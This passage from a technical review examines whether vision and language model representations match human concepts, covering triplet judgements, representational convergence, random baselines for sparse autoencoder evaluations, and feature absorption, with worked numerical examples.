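The original models were good at category boundaries but much worse at relating broad categories to each other. Of these models, a classifier trained on labels scored lowest on broad categories, at 36 per cent, which was barely above chance. DINOv2, which learns from images without labels, scored highest, at 57 per cent. Training on labels seems to have helped models separate the named classes but not learn how those classes fit into larger groups. For instance, one classifier placed pictures of lizards close to pictures of some plants and fruit with similar colours, textures or backgrounds.

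To improve the models, the researchers fitted a linear transformation of one model's vectors to the THINGS judgements. The transformed model predicted 61.7 per cent of the human choices in the test data, against a ceiling of 66.7. They then used this model to judge millions of new triplets and trained other models to imitate its judgements. On broad categories, the retrained models agreed with the most common human answer more often than people agreed with each other. This is possible because a model that always gives the typical answer is more consistent than a typical person.

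This improvement required human judgements, so it does not show that compression produces the human hierarchy. But a linear transformation can only reweight and combine information that the vectors already contain. Its success suggests that the original model encoded much of what is needed to predict people's choices but gave other properties more weight.

### What flexible fitting can hide

Fitting a transformation before testing for a match can create much of the agreement. Suppose the model in the dolphin example stores two numbers for each thing, +1 for an animal or −1 for a tool, and +2 for sea or −2 for land. The dot product is −3 for dolphin and horse and 3 for dolphin and anchor, so the model picks the horse as the odd one out. If researchers multiply the first number by 3, the dot products become 5 and −5. The model then picks the anchor and agrees with the people on all four triplets.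 The fitted version is good evidence that the model distinguishes animals from tools, but it no longer shows that the model originally gave more weight to sea and land.

Avitan and Golan tested whether researchers could still tell models apart after such fitting. They fitted a full linear transformation of each of 20 image models to the THINGS judgements. For a model that represents each picture with 1,000 numbers, the transformation has a million adjustable entries. Several fitted models predicted human choices almost as well as the disagreement between people allows, and none was clearly the best.

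The researchers then tested whether this method could identify the right model. They used one fitted model to simulate choices with as much random variation as real people show, refitted all 20 original models to these choices, and checked whether the model that generated them predicted new ones best. Even with 4.2 million triplets for fitting, it did so less than 80 per cent of the time, and with 100,000 it did so less than half the time (chance is 5 per cent).

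Giving every model the same number of adjustable entries did not help. The errors were also systematic: one version of the image–text model CLIP often predicted the choices best even when another model had generated them. In a larger set of 30 models, the best predictor had the same type of training as the true model (with labels, without labels, or with captions) only 73.7 per cent of the time. So if an unsupervised model best predicts human judgements after flexible fitting, that is weak evidence that unsupervised learning made it human-like.

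Less flexible fitting made the right model easier to identify but made predictions less accurate. Researchers who want to know how a model organises objects by itself should therefore also report its score without fitting.

### Do different models converge?

Researchers can also test for a match indirectly by comparing models with each other. If networks with different designs and training data represent the same things as similar, the cause is probably something in the data, and people who learn about the same world might come to see those things as similar too. The natural abstraction hypothesis is a similar claim about summaries of the physical world.

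In 2024 Huh, Cheung, Wang and Isola proposed the Platonic representation hypothesis, named after Plato's idea of a reality behind appearances. It holds that as networks grow and learn from more data, their representations converge towards a shared statistical model of the world, whether they learn from images, text or something else. One of their tests used 1,024 captioned pictures from Wikipedia. Better language models had representations of the captions that more closely matched image models' representations of the pictures.

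One of their measures counts shared neighbours. For each picture, they list the k other pictures with the most similar vectors in an image model, then do the same for its caption in a language model. If the two lists share three out of ten neighbours, that picture scores 0.3. The overall score is the average across pictures.

Unrelated models would also share a few neighbours. With n items, each neighbour on one list has a k in n − 1 chance of being on the other, so the expected score is

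k / (n − 1).

The score expected by chance is 10/1,023, or about 0.01, for 10 neighbours among 1,024 items. With 101 items, it would be 0.1. *Back into Plato's Cave* (Koepke, Zverev and colleagues, 2026) reports a score of 0.135 for the image model DINOv2 and a small language model on the Wikipedia data. That is nearly 14 times chance, but the two models still share only about 1.4 of every 10 neighbours.

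### Scores that rise with the size of the network

Other similarity scores have a much higher chance level. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) identifies two reasons why larger networks can get higher similarity scores even when they have nothing in common.

Two unrelated models can look similar just because their vectors are wide, meaning that each vector has many entries. Centred kernel alignment (CKA), a popular score from 0 to 1, compares the overall pattern of similarities in two models. Random vectors with many entries are almost at right angles to each other, so each item is similar to itself and to hardly anything else. This is true in both models, so their similarity tables look much the same. For n items and vectors of d unrelated random numbers, CKA is roughly d/(d + n). With 1,024 items, that is 0.11 for vectors of 128 numbers and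 0.80 for vectors of 4,096.

The other is depth. Researchers usually don't know which layers of two networks correspond, so they compare every pair of layers and report the best score. Two 2-layer networks give 4 comparisons, and two 32-layer networks give 1,024. If the scores were independent draws from a bell curve, the best of 4 would be about one standard deviation above the average, and the best of 1,024 would be more than three above it. Neighbouring layers resemble each other, so the real effect is smaller, but it still raises the best score for deeper networks.

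Gröger and colleagues correct for both with a permutation test:

1. Calculate the score for the real pairs of pictures and captions, including the search for the best layers.
2. Shuffle the captions so that they no longer belong to their pictures, using the same shuffle for every layer, and repeat the whole calculation.
3. Do this many times, for example 200, and find the threshold τ that only about 5 per cent of all the scores exceed.
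4. Convert the real score s into (s − τ)/(1 − τ), or into 0 if it is below the threshold.

If the real score is 0.60 and the threshold is 0.50, the corrected score is 0.20. Perfect agreement still scores 1. The search for the best layers must be repeated in every shuffle, because correcting each pair of layers separately and then taking the maximum would favor deep networks again.

The researchers applied the test to 204 pairs of image and language models. The table gives the correlation between each score and the language model's ability.

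| Measure | Before correction | After correction |
|---|---|---|
| CKA | 0.86 | 0.45 |
| Procrustes distance (another comparison of overall shape) | 0.89 | 0.39 |
| Shared neighbours | about 0.85 | about 0.85 |

Gröger and colleagues conclude that the evidence for convergence in overall structure largely disappears. That seems a little strong when the correlations are still around 0.4, but most of the trend appears to come from the size of the networks. Different models increasingly place the same items near each other, though not at the same distances. The researchers therefore propose a weaker "Aristotelian" hypothesis, that networks converge on shared neighbourhoods.

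### How local are the shared neighbourhoods?

Koepke and colleagues argue that even these neighbourhoods are rather coarse. Ten neighbours are about 1 per cent of a 1,024-item collection, which may contain nothing very similar to a given picture. Two models can then have the same neighbours for that picture only because there are no better candidates. In a larger collection, an image model might match a photo of a car to one of another car taken from the same angle, while a language model matches the first photo's caption to one that mentions the same make.

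To test this, they kept the original items as queries but searched larger collections for their neighbours in each model. Between DINOv2 and the language model, the score for 10 neighbours fell from 0.135 to 0.008 when the collection grew to 15 million items. The score expected by chance fell much further, to less than one in a million, so the two models are certainly related. But pairs of models of the same type still scored between 0.35 and 0.62 in the large collections, so having more items to choose from does not fully explain the drop. When the number of neighbours was always 1 per cent of the collection, the agreement between image and language models stayed about the same.

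Whether better language models agree more with DINOv2 also depends on the size of the neighbourhood. With a million items, they no longer agreed more about the 10 nearest neighbours, but they still did when a neighbourhood was 1 per cent of the collection. In the original small test, agreement did not keep rising with ability among recent language models when the researchers measured ability with tests of reasoning and knowledge.

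More detailed captions closed only part of the gap. Koepke and colleagues had a model write descriptions of ImageNet pictures and found that the benefit levelled off at 100 to 250 words. RSA correlations between image and language models then reached 51 to 58 per cent of the level between image models. Most of the agreement lay in a few broad directions of variation. The correlation was 0.75 with only the three main directions and 0.55 with all of them.

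Image and language models share some fine structure, at least when the captions are detailed. Within single ImageNet classes, such as pictures of one kind of dog, their agreement reached 77 to 85 per cent of the level between image models. This result fits less well with the idea that the models match on categories and differ on details.

For human concepts, coarse agreement may matter more, since a word like *dog* also ignores pose and background. But the agreement doesn't show that images and text lead to human categories independently, because people wrote the original captions and chose most of the pictures.

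### Shared dimensions in 162 image models

Whether models converge with each other and whether they agree with people are separate questions. Mahner, Lam and colleagues (2026) connect them in *Characterizing universal object representations across vision models*. They looked for dimensions that recur across 162 image models and asked people what those dimensions contain. The models differed in design and were trained with labels, captions, images alone or other visual tasks.

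The researchers ran 22,248 THINGS pictures through each model, 12 for each kind of object, and put the similarity of every two pictures in a table S. They then searched for a smaller table W, with 50 non-negative numbers for each picture, such that

S ≈ W Wᵀ.

Each column of W is a dimension, and the 162 models gave 8,100 dimensions in total. For every two models, the researchers paired their dimensions one to one to get the best overall match. A dimension's universality is its average agreement with its partners in the other 161 models, minus the agreement expected if the pictures were shuffled. A score of 1 would mean that every model has the same dimension, and 0 means agreement no better than chance.

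Scores ranged from almost 0 to 0.54. Repeated runs on the same model typically reached 0.84, so even the most widely shared dimensions varied a good deal between models. Untrained networks and raw pixels scored close to 0.

People then looked at the 64 pictures that scored highest on each of 1,059 representative dimensions and judged whether the pictures shared a concept, an appearance, both or neither. They chose "neither" for 78 per cent of the least shared dimensions and 4 per cent of the most shared. They saw a common concept in 80 per cent of the most shared dimensions, with or without a common appearance. The raters agreed only moderately, but a test without raters gave a similar result. In the most shared tenth of the dimensions, differences between kinds of object accounted for about 78 per cent of the variation, compared with about 29 per cent in the least shared tenth.

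The more universal half of a model's dimensions also predicted people's odd-one-out choices better, getting 42 per cent right on average, compared with 37 per cent for the other half. Both figures are much closer to the 33 per cent expected by chance than to two-thirds, the highest score possible given how often people disagree with each other. Models with more universal dimensions matched people better, with a correlation of 0.76.

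This is some of the best evidence that what different networks have in common is also what people can recognise. However, the choice of pictures probably strengthens the result. THINGS contains 12 examples of each object, all the objects have names, and most of the pictures show the object clearly in the centre. This makes it easy for a dimension to group pictures by kind of object. The models ranked in roughly the same order on ObjectNet, whose pictures have more clutter and unusual viewpoints, but those pictures also show everyday objects. Mahner and colleagues also note that people designed most of the models for tasks that people find useful.

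The table W is a lossy compression of a model's similarities, since it replaces about 247 million pairs with 1.1 million numbers. Mahner and colleagues removed each dimension in turn and measured how much worse W reproduced the similarities. The most important finding for compression is that this loss had almost no relationship with universality (a correlation of 0.01). On average, removing a dimension that people couldn't interpret reduced accuracy as much as removing one for animals or food.

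Shortening W by keeping only the most useful dimensions would therefore not generally favor the human-like ones. This counts against the simple idea that human concepts are the parts of a representation that save the most bits, but it doesn't rule out a role for compression in training. The test measures how well W describes the similarities inside a finished network. Shared dimensions might matter more for how well the network describes pictures, which the test doesn't measure. The method also cannot separate features that a network stores in superposition, so some of the uninterpretable dimensions may be mixtures of features that would make sense individually.

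The study has a small amount of evidence on the effect of the training task, from 25 networks with the same design and training images but different visual tasks. Their dimensions were less universal than those of most other models, but differed clearly by task. Recognising objects gave the most universal dimensions, and removing noise from pictures gave the least. Removing noise means rebuilding a picture from a damaged copy, which is closer to lossy compression than naming the picture's contents is. In these networks, at least, learning to rebuild pictures produced fewer of the shared dimensions than learning categories supplied by people.

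## Matching single units to named concepts, and what random units score

Two networks can represent the same pictures as similar even if no unit in one matches a unit in the other. To find out whether a particular unit stands for faces or for striped bellies, researchers have to compare its activity with the concept directly.

### Faces, cats and overlapping pixels

The most famous early result came from Google, where in 2012 Quoc Le and colleagues trained a large sparse autoencoder on 10 million unlabelled frames from YouTube videos, then searched its neurons for one that could tell faces from other pictures. The best neuron classified 81.7 per cent of the test images correctly, compared with 64.8 per cent for always answering "no face". Another neuron detected cats with about 75 per cent accuracy.

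In control tests, the best neuron in the same network with random weights scored about 67 per cent on faces, and the best of 100,000 simple linear filters scored 74. Removing pictures of faces from the training data lowered the best trained neuron's score to 72.5. So the network learned something about faces from seeing them, although its best neuron beat the best filter by only about eight points. The researchers also needed labels to find that neuron, even though training used none.

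Network Dissection, which Bau and colleagues published in 2017, made the search systematic. As Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025), in *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, describe it, the method takes pictures in which people have labelled every pixel and scores each pairing of a unit with a concept by

overlap = (pixels where the unit is active and the concept is present) / (pixels where either is true).

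Bau and colleagues also found far fewer matches after randomly rotating a layer's units, so in the networks they studied, single neurons matched human concepts better than random directions did.

The overlap score penalises descriptions that are too broad or too narrow. Oikarinen and colleagues illustrate this with a unit that is active for pets, tested on pictures of two dogs, a cat, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo.

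| Description | Share of active pictures that fit it | Share of fitting pictures that activate the unit | Overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dog | 0.67 | 1 | 0.67 |
| Cat | 0.33 | 1 | 0.33 |
| Pet | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Animal | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

People who see only the pictures that activate a unit can't tell whether "pet" or "animal" describes it better, yet showing people a unit's strongest examples is perhaps the most common way to check a description. Oikarinen and colleagues ran two tests on 18 scores for how well a concept matches a unit. They deleted half of the concept's labels at random in one test and added false labels in the other, and checked whether each score fell. Only five scores passed both tests: overlap, the F-score, correlation, cosine similarity and the area under the precision–recall curve.

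### Descriptions, probes and edits

Researchers now mostly run unit-level tests on sparse autoencoders (SAEs), and three tests are common. They correspond roughly to the claims that people can describe a unit, that it matches a concept, and that the model uses it. Korznikov and colleagues ran all three.

**Automated descriptions.** A language model reads up to 15 texts that strongly activate a unit and writes a short description, such as "math expressions". A second language model is given the description and 100 new texts, half of which activate the unit, and predicts which ones do. The score is the share of correct predictions, averaged over 200 randomly chosen units.

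In sparse probing, researchers start with a concept, such as a profession or a programming language, and collect texts with and without it. They find the unit whose average activity differs most between the two sets and train a simple classifier on that unit alone. Guessing scores 0.50. A more lenient version uses the best five units.

**Causal editing.** The RAVEL test checks whether changing units changes the model's output. While the model processes the word "Paris", the researchers replace some of the SAE's values with those for "Tokyo", choosing the units with a trained mask. The model's output should now place Paris in Japan but still give French as the language spoken there. The score averages success at changing the chosen fact and at leaving the others unchanged.

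Each test has a limitation. The language model writes its description to fit the unit, so a good score doesn't show that people already had the concept. Probing finds the unit that best matches a concept but doesn't measure what else activates that unit. The mask in the editing test can select many units, so a successful edit is evidence about the group rather than any single unit.

### Why 90 per cent can mean 8 per cent

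The description test uses equal numbers of texts that do and don't activate the unit, but most SAE units are rarely active. In the dictionaries that Korznikov and colleagues trained on the language model Gemma 2 2B, a typical setting lets 160 of 73,728 units be active on each token, so an average unit is active on about 0.2 per cent of tokens.

Suppose a unit fires (is active) on 1 per cent of texts. A description of it misses 10 per cent of the firings and wrongly predicts a firing for 10 per cent of the other texts. A balanced test gives it 90 per cent. On 10,000 ordinary texts, the results are:

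| | Unit fires | Unit silent |
|---|---|---|
| Description predicts firing | 90 | 990 |
| Description predicts silence | 10 | 8,910 |

Only 90 of the 1,080 predicted firings are right, or about 8 per cent. For half of the predicted firings to be right, the false alarm rate would have to fall from 10 per cent to 0.9 per cent of silent texts, which would raise the balanced score only from 90 to 94.5. Small differences near the top of the scale can therefore reflect large differences in the share of predicted firings that are right.

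Fifty silent texts are also too few to measure such low rates for a single unit. A description that gives false alarms on 5 per cent of silent texts has about a one-in-thirteen chance of giving none in a sample of 50. Averages over 200 units are much steadier, but they can't be used to identify which descriptions to trust.

Balanced tests are especially lenient towards broad descriptions. Suppose a unit fires on all texts about dogs and no others, and that these make up 1 per cent of texts, while 5 per cent are about animals. In a test with 50 texts on which the unit fires and 50 on which it is silent, the description "animals" correctly predicts all 50 firings and makes about two mistakes on the silent texts, so it scores 98 per cent. On ordinary text, four out of five of its predicted firings would be wrong. The test can barely distinguish "dog" from "animal", a difference that matters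 a lot to people when they name things.

Balancing the test is practical because researchers would otherwise need 10,000 random texts to get about 100 firings from this unit. They could keep the balanced sample and report both error rates along with how often the unit fires in random texts, so that readers could calculate the expected results for random texts. To estimate a low false-alarm rate, they would still need many more texts on which the unit doesn't fire.

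### Three meanings of "learning a concept"

Zhang, Lin and Lee (2026), in *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation*, define stricter standards by treating a concept as a set C of points in a model's activation space. The region θ contains the points where a chosen unit, or every unit in a chosen group, is active. There are then three ways in which the units might have learned the concept:

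- **Detection:** θ contains all of C, but may contain much else. A unit that is always active detects every concept.
- **Separation:** θ contains all of C and none of the other observed data.
- **Approximation:** θ also leaves out the parts of the space where no data have appeared yet, so it fits C closely on every side.

The error in separation is

μ(C \ θ) + μ(θ \ C),

the share of data in the concept that the units miss, plus the share of data outside it that they wrongly include. The approximation error has the same form but covers the whole space, not just the observed data.

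In the standard ReLU design, each unit is active on one side of a flat boundary, so one unit can separate a concept only if a single flat cut divides it from everything else. If dogs lie in the middle of a ring of other animals, no single cut will work. Several units can still enclose the dogs if the concept counts as present only when all of the units are active. This works if no other data lie inside the smallest convex region around the concept. Units combined this way can approximate the concept's region to any accuracy only if the region itself is convex. Many researchers believe human categories are convex.

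Zhang and colleagues tested this on artificial concepts in two dimensions. The table gives F-scores, with the number of units in each group in brackets.

| Task | SAE | One unit | Group of units |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate a concept that one cut can't isolate | ReLU | 0.41 | 0.85 (4) |
| Separate a concept that one cut can't isolate | TopK | 0.46 | 0.96 (3) |
| Approximate a concept that overlaps one other | ReLU | 0.71 | 0.93 (4) |
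| Approximate a concept that overlaps three others | ReLU | 0.28 | 0.63 (5) |

Groups of units did much better than single units, but results from two-dimensional data are weak evidence of how often single units would fail in a language model, where thousands of dimensions give a flat cut many more ways to separate a concept. The theorems also establish when suitable boundaries exist, but not whether training will find them.

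The unit that best matches a concept may have a different concept as its own best label. In the pets example, if the dictionary has no better unit for dogs, a search for "dog" will return the pet unit, but that unit's best label is "pet", so calling it the dog unit would be a mistake. Zhang and colleagues found more of these mismatches when concepts overlapped.

### Changing one thing in a picture

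Groups of units also help when a concept is split between them. One unit might respond to striped bellies on small birds and another to striped bellies on large ones, so the concept is present if either is active. Klotz, Dantas and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations*, find such groups with a greedy search. They take the unit that best matches the human labels, remove the examples it covers, look for another unit that covers the rest, and stop at three units or when the F-score no longer improves.

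A flexible search can find a match in anything. A dictionary of 4,096 units has more than 11 billion possible sets of three. Klotz and colleagues therefore run the same search on an untrained SAE and subtract its score from the trained SAE's. The untrained SAE's score rises with the size of the dictionary.

The study used two collections of photographs: CUB, which has labels for 312 attributes of birds, and COCO, which has labels for the objects in everyday scenes. The SAEs learned from the representations of two image models, CLIP and DINOv2. Groups of units consistently matched the labels better than single units did, but both scored well below classifiers trained on the same representations with labels. So the image models encoded more about these concepts than the SAEs separated into units.

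A unit can match a label for the wrong reason. If birds with striped bellies usually sit on reeds, a detector of reeds will score well. To check this, Klotz and colleagues used an image generator to make pairs of pictures that differ in one respect, such as a bird whose belly changes from solid to striped, and removed failed edits by hand. The matching units for "striped" should switch on and those for "solid" should switch off. Their second score is

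(change in how often the added concept's units are active) − (change in how often the removed concept's units are active).

If the "striped" units become active in an extra 40 per cent of pictures and the "solid" units in 30 per cent fewer, the score is 0.4 + 0.3 = 0.7. A detector of reeds would score 0 because the reeds don't change.

The matching score and the paired-picture score were both clearly lower for an untrained SAE and for random activity than for trained SAEs, and the paired-picture score fell almost to zero. Three older scores were less reliable. One barely changed, another showed the difference on COCO but not on CUB, and the third was higher for the untrained SAE than for the trained ones.

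The two new scores sometimes disagreed. On the bird pictures, the matching score of TopK dictionaries kept rising up to 2,048 units, but their paired-picture score peaked early and then dropped sharply. On COCO, the two scores were barely correlated across dictionaries when groups of units were allowed, and negatively correlated for single units. Correlation with human labels is therefore not a sufficient test, even after subtracting the score of a random dictionary.

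The paired-picture test, which Klotz and colleagues describe as a causal check, shows what makes the units active. It gives no evidence that anything later in the model depends on those units, because the experiment changes the picture, not the units.

### Comparing with a set of human-chosen concepts

*A Geometric Unification of Concept Learning with Concept Cones* (Rocchi, Fel and Franchi, 2025) compares whole SAE dictionaries with concepts that people chose in advance. It uses a concept bottleneck model, an image classifier that predicts human-labelled attributes before it predicts the final category, to get a direction in the image model's activation space for each attribute. If an SAE has found the same concepts, a mixture of a few of its dictionary entries, with no negative weights, should reproduce each direction.

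They call the amount reproduced "coverage", and it turned out to be misleading. The table compares trained and random SAEs on representations from DINOv2.

| Pictures | SAE | Coverage | Human-labelled concepts predicted from all units (R²) | Agreement on the most active concepts (F-score) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Birds (CUB) | Trained | 0.14 | 0.86 | 0.12 |
| Birds (CUB) | Random | 0.74 | 0.77 | 0.09 |
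| ImageNet | Trained | 0.01 | 0.77 | 0.15 |
| ImageNet | Random | 0.87 | 0.27 | 0.05 |

Random directions are spread out in every direction, so some combination of them comes close to almost any target. A trained dictionary concentrates on directions found in the data. Rocchi and colleagues conclude that nobody should rely on coverage alone, and the trained SAEs did score better on the other measures.

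On the birds, though, a random SAE predicted the human-labelled concepts almost as well as the trained SAEs when the prediction could use all its units, because a linear readout can combine information that no single unit isolates. Even the trained SAEs had F-scores of only 0.12 and 0.15 for the most active concepts. The results are good evidence that what the trained SAEs learned is somewhat related to the human-chosen set, but not that it matches the set closely.

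### Dictionaries with random parts

An untrained SAE is an easy opponent. Korznikov and colleagues, whose synthetic experiment showed that SAEs can reconstruct data fairly well with mostly the wrong units, set up a harder comparison on real language models. They trained SAEs on Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3 8B, along with three variants in which some of the weights stayed random:

- **Frozen decoder:** the dictionary directions are random and never change, but the encoder still learns when each unit should be active.
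- **Frozen encoder:** random weights fix what each unit responds to. Training can adjust only its threshold and its dictionary direction.
- **Soft-frozen decoder:** the dictionary directions start out random and can move, but each must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its starting point. The encoder learns freely.

The best of these variants scored 0.87 on descriptions, compared with 0.90 for fully trained SAEs. The scores were 0.69 and 0.72 on probing, and 0.73 and 0.72 on editing. Korznikov and colleagues conclude that the standard tests can't confirm that an SAE has learned meaningful features.

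But a different variant supplies the best score on different tests. These are the full results for one SAE design, BatchTopK, at the middle of Gemma:

| Variant | Variance explained | Probing, one unit | Probing, five units | Editing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.85 | 0.72 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.72 | 0.73 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.80 | 0.55 |
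| Frozen encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.73 | 0.64 |

The probing figure comes from the frozen decoder, which did badly on editing, while the editing figure comes from the soft-frozen one. The fully frozen variants scored clearly lower on editing than the trained SAE. An edit that did nothing would score about 0.5, because it would never change the chosen fact and never disturb the others, so the gap is larger than it looks.

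This also limits what we can conclude from the other models and layers. At a later layer of Gemma and in Llama, every variant of this design, including the fully trained SAEs, scored between 0.48 and 0.53 on editing. Frozen SAEs score about the same as trained ones there mainly because none of the edits work.

Units in the soft-frozen variant can still learn a good deal about a real feature. A direction can keep a similarity of 0.8 with its random start and still reach 0.6 with an unrelated target, since 0.8² + 0.6² = 1. By comparison, two random directions in Gemma's 2,304-dimensional space typically have a similarity of about 0.02. This freedom to learn seems to matter. When Korznikov and colleagues tightened the limit from 0.8 to 0.95, the editing score fell from 0.73 to 0.68, and with completely fixed directions it was at most 0.56.

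They still have a reasonable argument for taking this variant seriously. After 5 per cent of training, an ordinary SAE already explained 80 per cent of the variance, compared with 86 per cent at the end, and most of its directions had barely moved. Perhaps ordinary SAEs also get most of their performance from small adjustments to random directions. If so, the soft-frozen variant is more like an ordinary SAE than a null baseline, which would count against ordinary SAEs.

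The frozen encoder is the most relevant comparison for the description and probing tests, because both depend on when a unit is active, which the encoder determines. If only the decoder is frozen, the encoder can still learn to respond to French text or legal terms, so a good score is not surprising. With a frozen encoder, only about 30 per cent of units had description scores above 0.7, while the soft-frozen SAE averaged 0.88. Learned activation patterns are evidently much easier to describe than random ones.

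Even so, the frozen encoder scored 0.64 on probing, where guessing would score 0.50. Its advantage over guessing was nearly two-thirds of the trained SAE's. Korznikov and colleagues point to the size of the dictionary as an explanation. Among 73,728 random directions, the one closest to any given target will have a similarity of about 0.09 with it, over four times the typical value. That match is weak but can be enough to help a classifier.

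### How noisy are the tests?

*Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, 2026) measured how much the standard scores change when the same SAE is retested with a different random seed. Two single-run scores have to differ by at least 0.035 on one-unit probing, or 0.016 on descriptions, for the difference to be reliable.

By that standard, one run could not distinguish probing scores of 0.69 and 0.72. This weakens the claim that the frozen SAE is as good as the trained one, because a noisy test will miss real differences. Korznikov and colleagues repeated their main comparisons with three seeds. The trained SAEs scored significantly higher in 21 of 30 comparisons on one-unit probing and in 20 of 30 on editing. They also scored higher on five-unit probing, beating the best frozen variant by about 0.03 to 0.07, where a reliable difference requires a gap of 0.012.

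Chanin found worse problems in two other tests, which remove units and measure the effect on classifiers. At some settings, their scores fell as the SAEs trained, as if an untrained SAE were better. The most reliable alternative was a version of probing that used 113 data sets instead of five, though it still could not reliably separate variants of the same design. Another weakness of description scores is that choices in the scoring pipeline account for most of their variance, according to *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (2026).

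So Korznikov and colleagues are right on the narrow point that a high score on these tests doesn't guarantee that an SAE has found the right units. But their results don't show that training an SAE achieves nothing, and they say they are criticising the evaluations, not SAEs as such.

### Interpretable units in a network that has learned nothing

Another kind of control randomises the language model and trains the SAE normally. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) did this in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, using Pythia language models of 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They compared the trained models with the same models before training and with versions whose weights they had replaced with random numbers of similar size.

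In the description test, a language model sees texts with certain tokens marked and judges whether the marks fit the unit's description. For the largest model, the scores for the trained and randomised versions overlapped. In a further control, the trained model received a fresh random vector each time a token appeared, so that two uses of the same word had nothing in common. Scores then fell close to chance. The test therefore gives low scores when there is no pattern to describe, and the higher scores for the randomised networks show that their units did follow some pattern.

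The units an SAE learns from a random network probably respond mostly to particular tokens. The network still receives the same vector every time the word "nature" appears, and its random layers don't completely scramble it, so an SAE can learn a unit that is active only on "nature". Heap and colleagues measured how widely each unit's activity was spread over different tokens. The spread increased in later layers of the trained model but tended to stay low in the randomised ones. They also suggest that random layers may make their inputs sparser, which would help an SAE, but they leave open which explanation matters more.

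Several people made a similar point in *Can somebody ELI5 how much I should update on the recent SAE*, a forum discussion of the first version of the paper. One commenter argued that single-token units are the easiest to describe, so they raise the average score for random networks. The same commenter had found a unit in a trained model that tracked position in the text, and did not expect a random network to produce one. Others blamed the scoring method and expected units from trained models to be much better.

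In their discussion, Heap and colleagues also quote a 2023 Anthropic experiment on a small one-layer model. When the model's weights were random, the SAE found many single-token units, but the researchers could make little sense of the others. Heap and colleagues acknowledge that description scores separated trained from random networks in that experiment, and they also found a wider gap in their own smaller models. They cite work on chess as well, where SAEs extracted much more meaningful structure from trained networks than from random ones. A useful chess concept, such as a knight attacking two pieces at once, doesn't correspond to any single item in the input.

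I think the replies explain the result well but don't remove the problem. A unit for "nature" is interpretable and even matches a word people use, but the match comes from the text and the tokenizer that split it, not from anything the network learned. An average description score counts such a unit the same as one that recognises sarcasm.

### What a convincing match must show

The right control depends on the claim, so a single "random baseline" can't cover everything.

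| Claim | What the result has to beat |
|---|---|
| The description predicts the unit's activity | Broader and narrower descriptions, on texts at their natural frequency |
| The unit matches a human concept | The best unit that the same search finds in a dictionary with a random encoder |
| The model learned the concept in training | The best unit from the same network with random weights |
| The model uses the unit | Equally large changes to other units |

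To show a convincing match, researchers should choose the concept before searching for the unit, and use separate data to find the unit and to score it. They should report both how often the unit is active when the concept is absent and how often it is inactive when the concept is present. Changing only the concept in an input should change the unit's activity, and changing only the unit's activity should change the model's output as expected for that concept, with little other effect. If the match needs a group of units, the random control must also use groups of the same size.

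None of these studies does all of this. Klotz and colleagues come closest on testing the match. They choose concepts in advance, run the same search on a random dictionary, and use pictures that differ in one respect. The natural next steps would be to run the same test on SAEs with frozen encoders, and to change the matched units to see whether the model's output changes accordingly.

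## How the compression objective distorts concepts

A language model can represent a human concept even if no single unit in its sparse autoencoder (SAE) matches that concept. An SAE is trained to reconstruct the model's activations accurately with few active units, and the units that do this best sometimes divide a concept where people would not.

### A unit for S-words that is silent on "short"

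In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) looked for units that detect a word's first letter, a concept with clear right answers. They trained a linear classifier for each letter on the activations of Gemma 2 2B, then found the SAE unit closest to each classifier's direction. In one SAE, the best unit for "starts with S" had an F-score of 0.81. It was active on most words that start with S but not on *short*, which instead activated a unit that responds to *short* and its variants.

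The *short* unit's direction contained a "starts with S" component about a fifth as large as the main unit's, but the *short* unit was about five times as active, so it contributed a similar amount of that feature. Switching it off greatly weakened the model's preference for the answer "S". After the researchers removed the "starts with S" component from its direction, switching it off no longer had a significant effect. So the model used the fact that *short* starts with S, but the SAE had encoded this fact in the *short* unit instead of the main one. Chanin and colleagues call this feature absorption.

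Suppose 10 per cent of words start with S and 1 per cent are the word *short*. Two codes can both reconstruct every word exactly. The first has one unit for starting with S and another for being *short*, and both activate on *short*. In the second, the *short* unit's direction is the sum of both features' directions, and the S unit does not activate on *short*.

| Code | Active units per 100 words | S-words that activate the general unit | Bits per word |
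|---|---|---|---|
| Separate units | 11 | 100% | 0.550 |
| Absorption | 10 | 90% | 0.517 |

The last column adds the entropies of the two units, which gives the number of bits needed to encode them separately. A code that encodes *short* only for words that start with S takes 0.516 bits, slightly less than absorption, so the human hierarchy can be described at least as efficiently. SAE training favors absorption because it counts every active unit separately, including a general feature that a specific one already implies.

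Chanin and colleagues prove the general case. Let p₁₁ be the probability that both features occur, p₁₀ the probability that only the general one does, and δ the share of the general feature that the specific unit takes over, from 0 to 1. The average total activation is

p₁₁(2 − δ) + p₁₀,

which is lowest at δ = 1, or complete absorption. The proof lets the specific unit's direction grow longer as it takes on more. If every direction must have length 1, a common rule in practice, the total activation on *short* falls only from 2 to √2, or about 1.41, but absorption is still cheaper.

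Absorption can occur even when the specific feature doesn't always imply the general one. In an artificial example where the general feature was present in 95 per cent of the specific feature's appearances, the general unit's activation was 0.67 when both features were present and 1 when the general feature occurred alone. Absorption also appeared in a BatchTopK SAE, which has no penalty on activations, because a unit saved on one feature can be used to reduce the error on another.

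To measure how common absorption is, the researchers took the words that the classifier got right and calculated the share on which all the letter's own units were inactive while one other unit clearly supplied the letter. They found absorption in every SAE they tested, including hundreds of published ones, and this absorption rate rose with larger dictionaries and fewer active units. *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues, 2025) reports a rate of 0.49 on a similar test of a BatchTopK dictionary with 65,536 units, about 40 of them active at a time.

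These rates are probably underestimates, since the test doesn't count units that are only weakened or cases where several units share the absorbed feature. This matters for anyone who wants to use a unit as an alarm, because a unit whose strongest examples all show deception, for instance, could still fail to activate on one particular kind of deception.

### Splitting and merging

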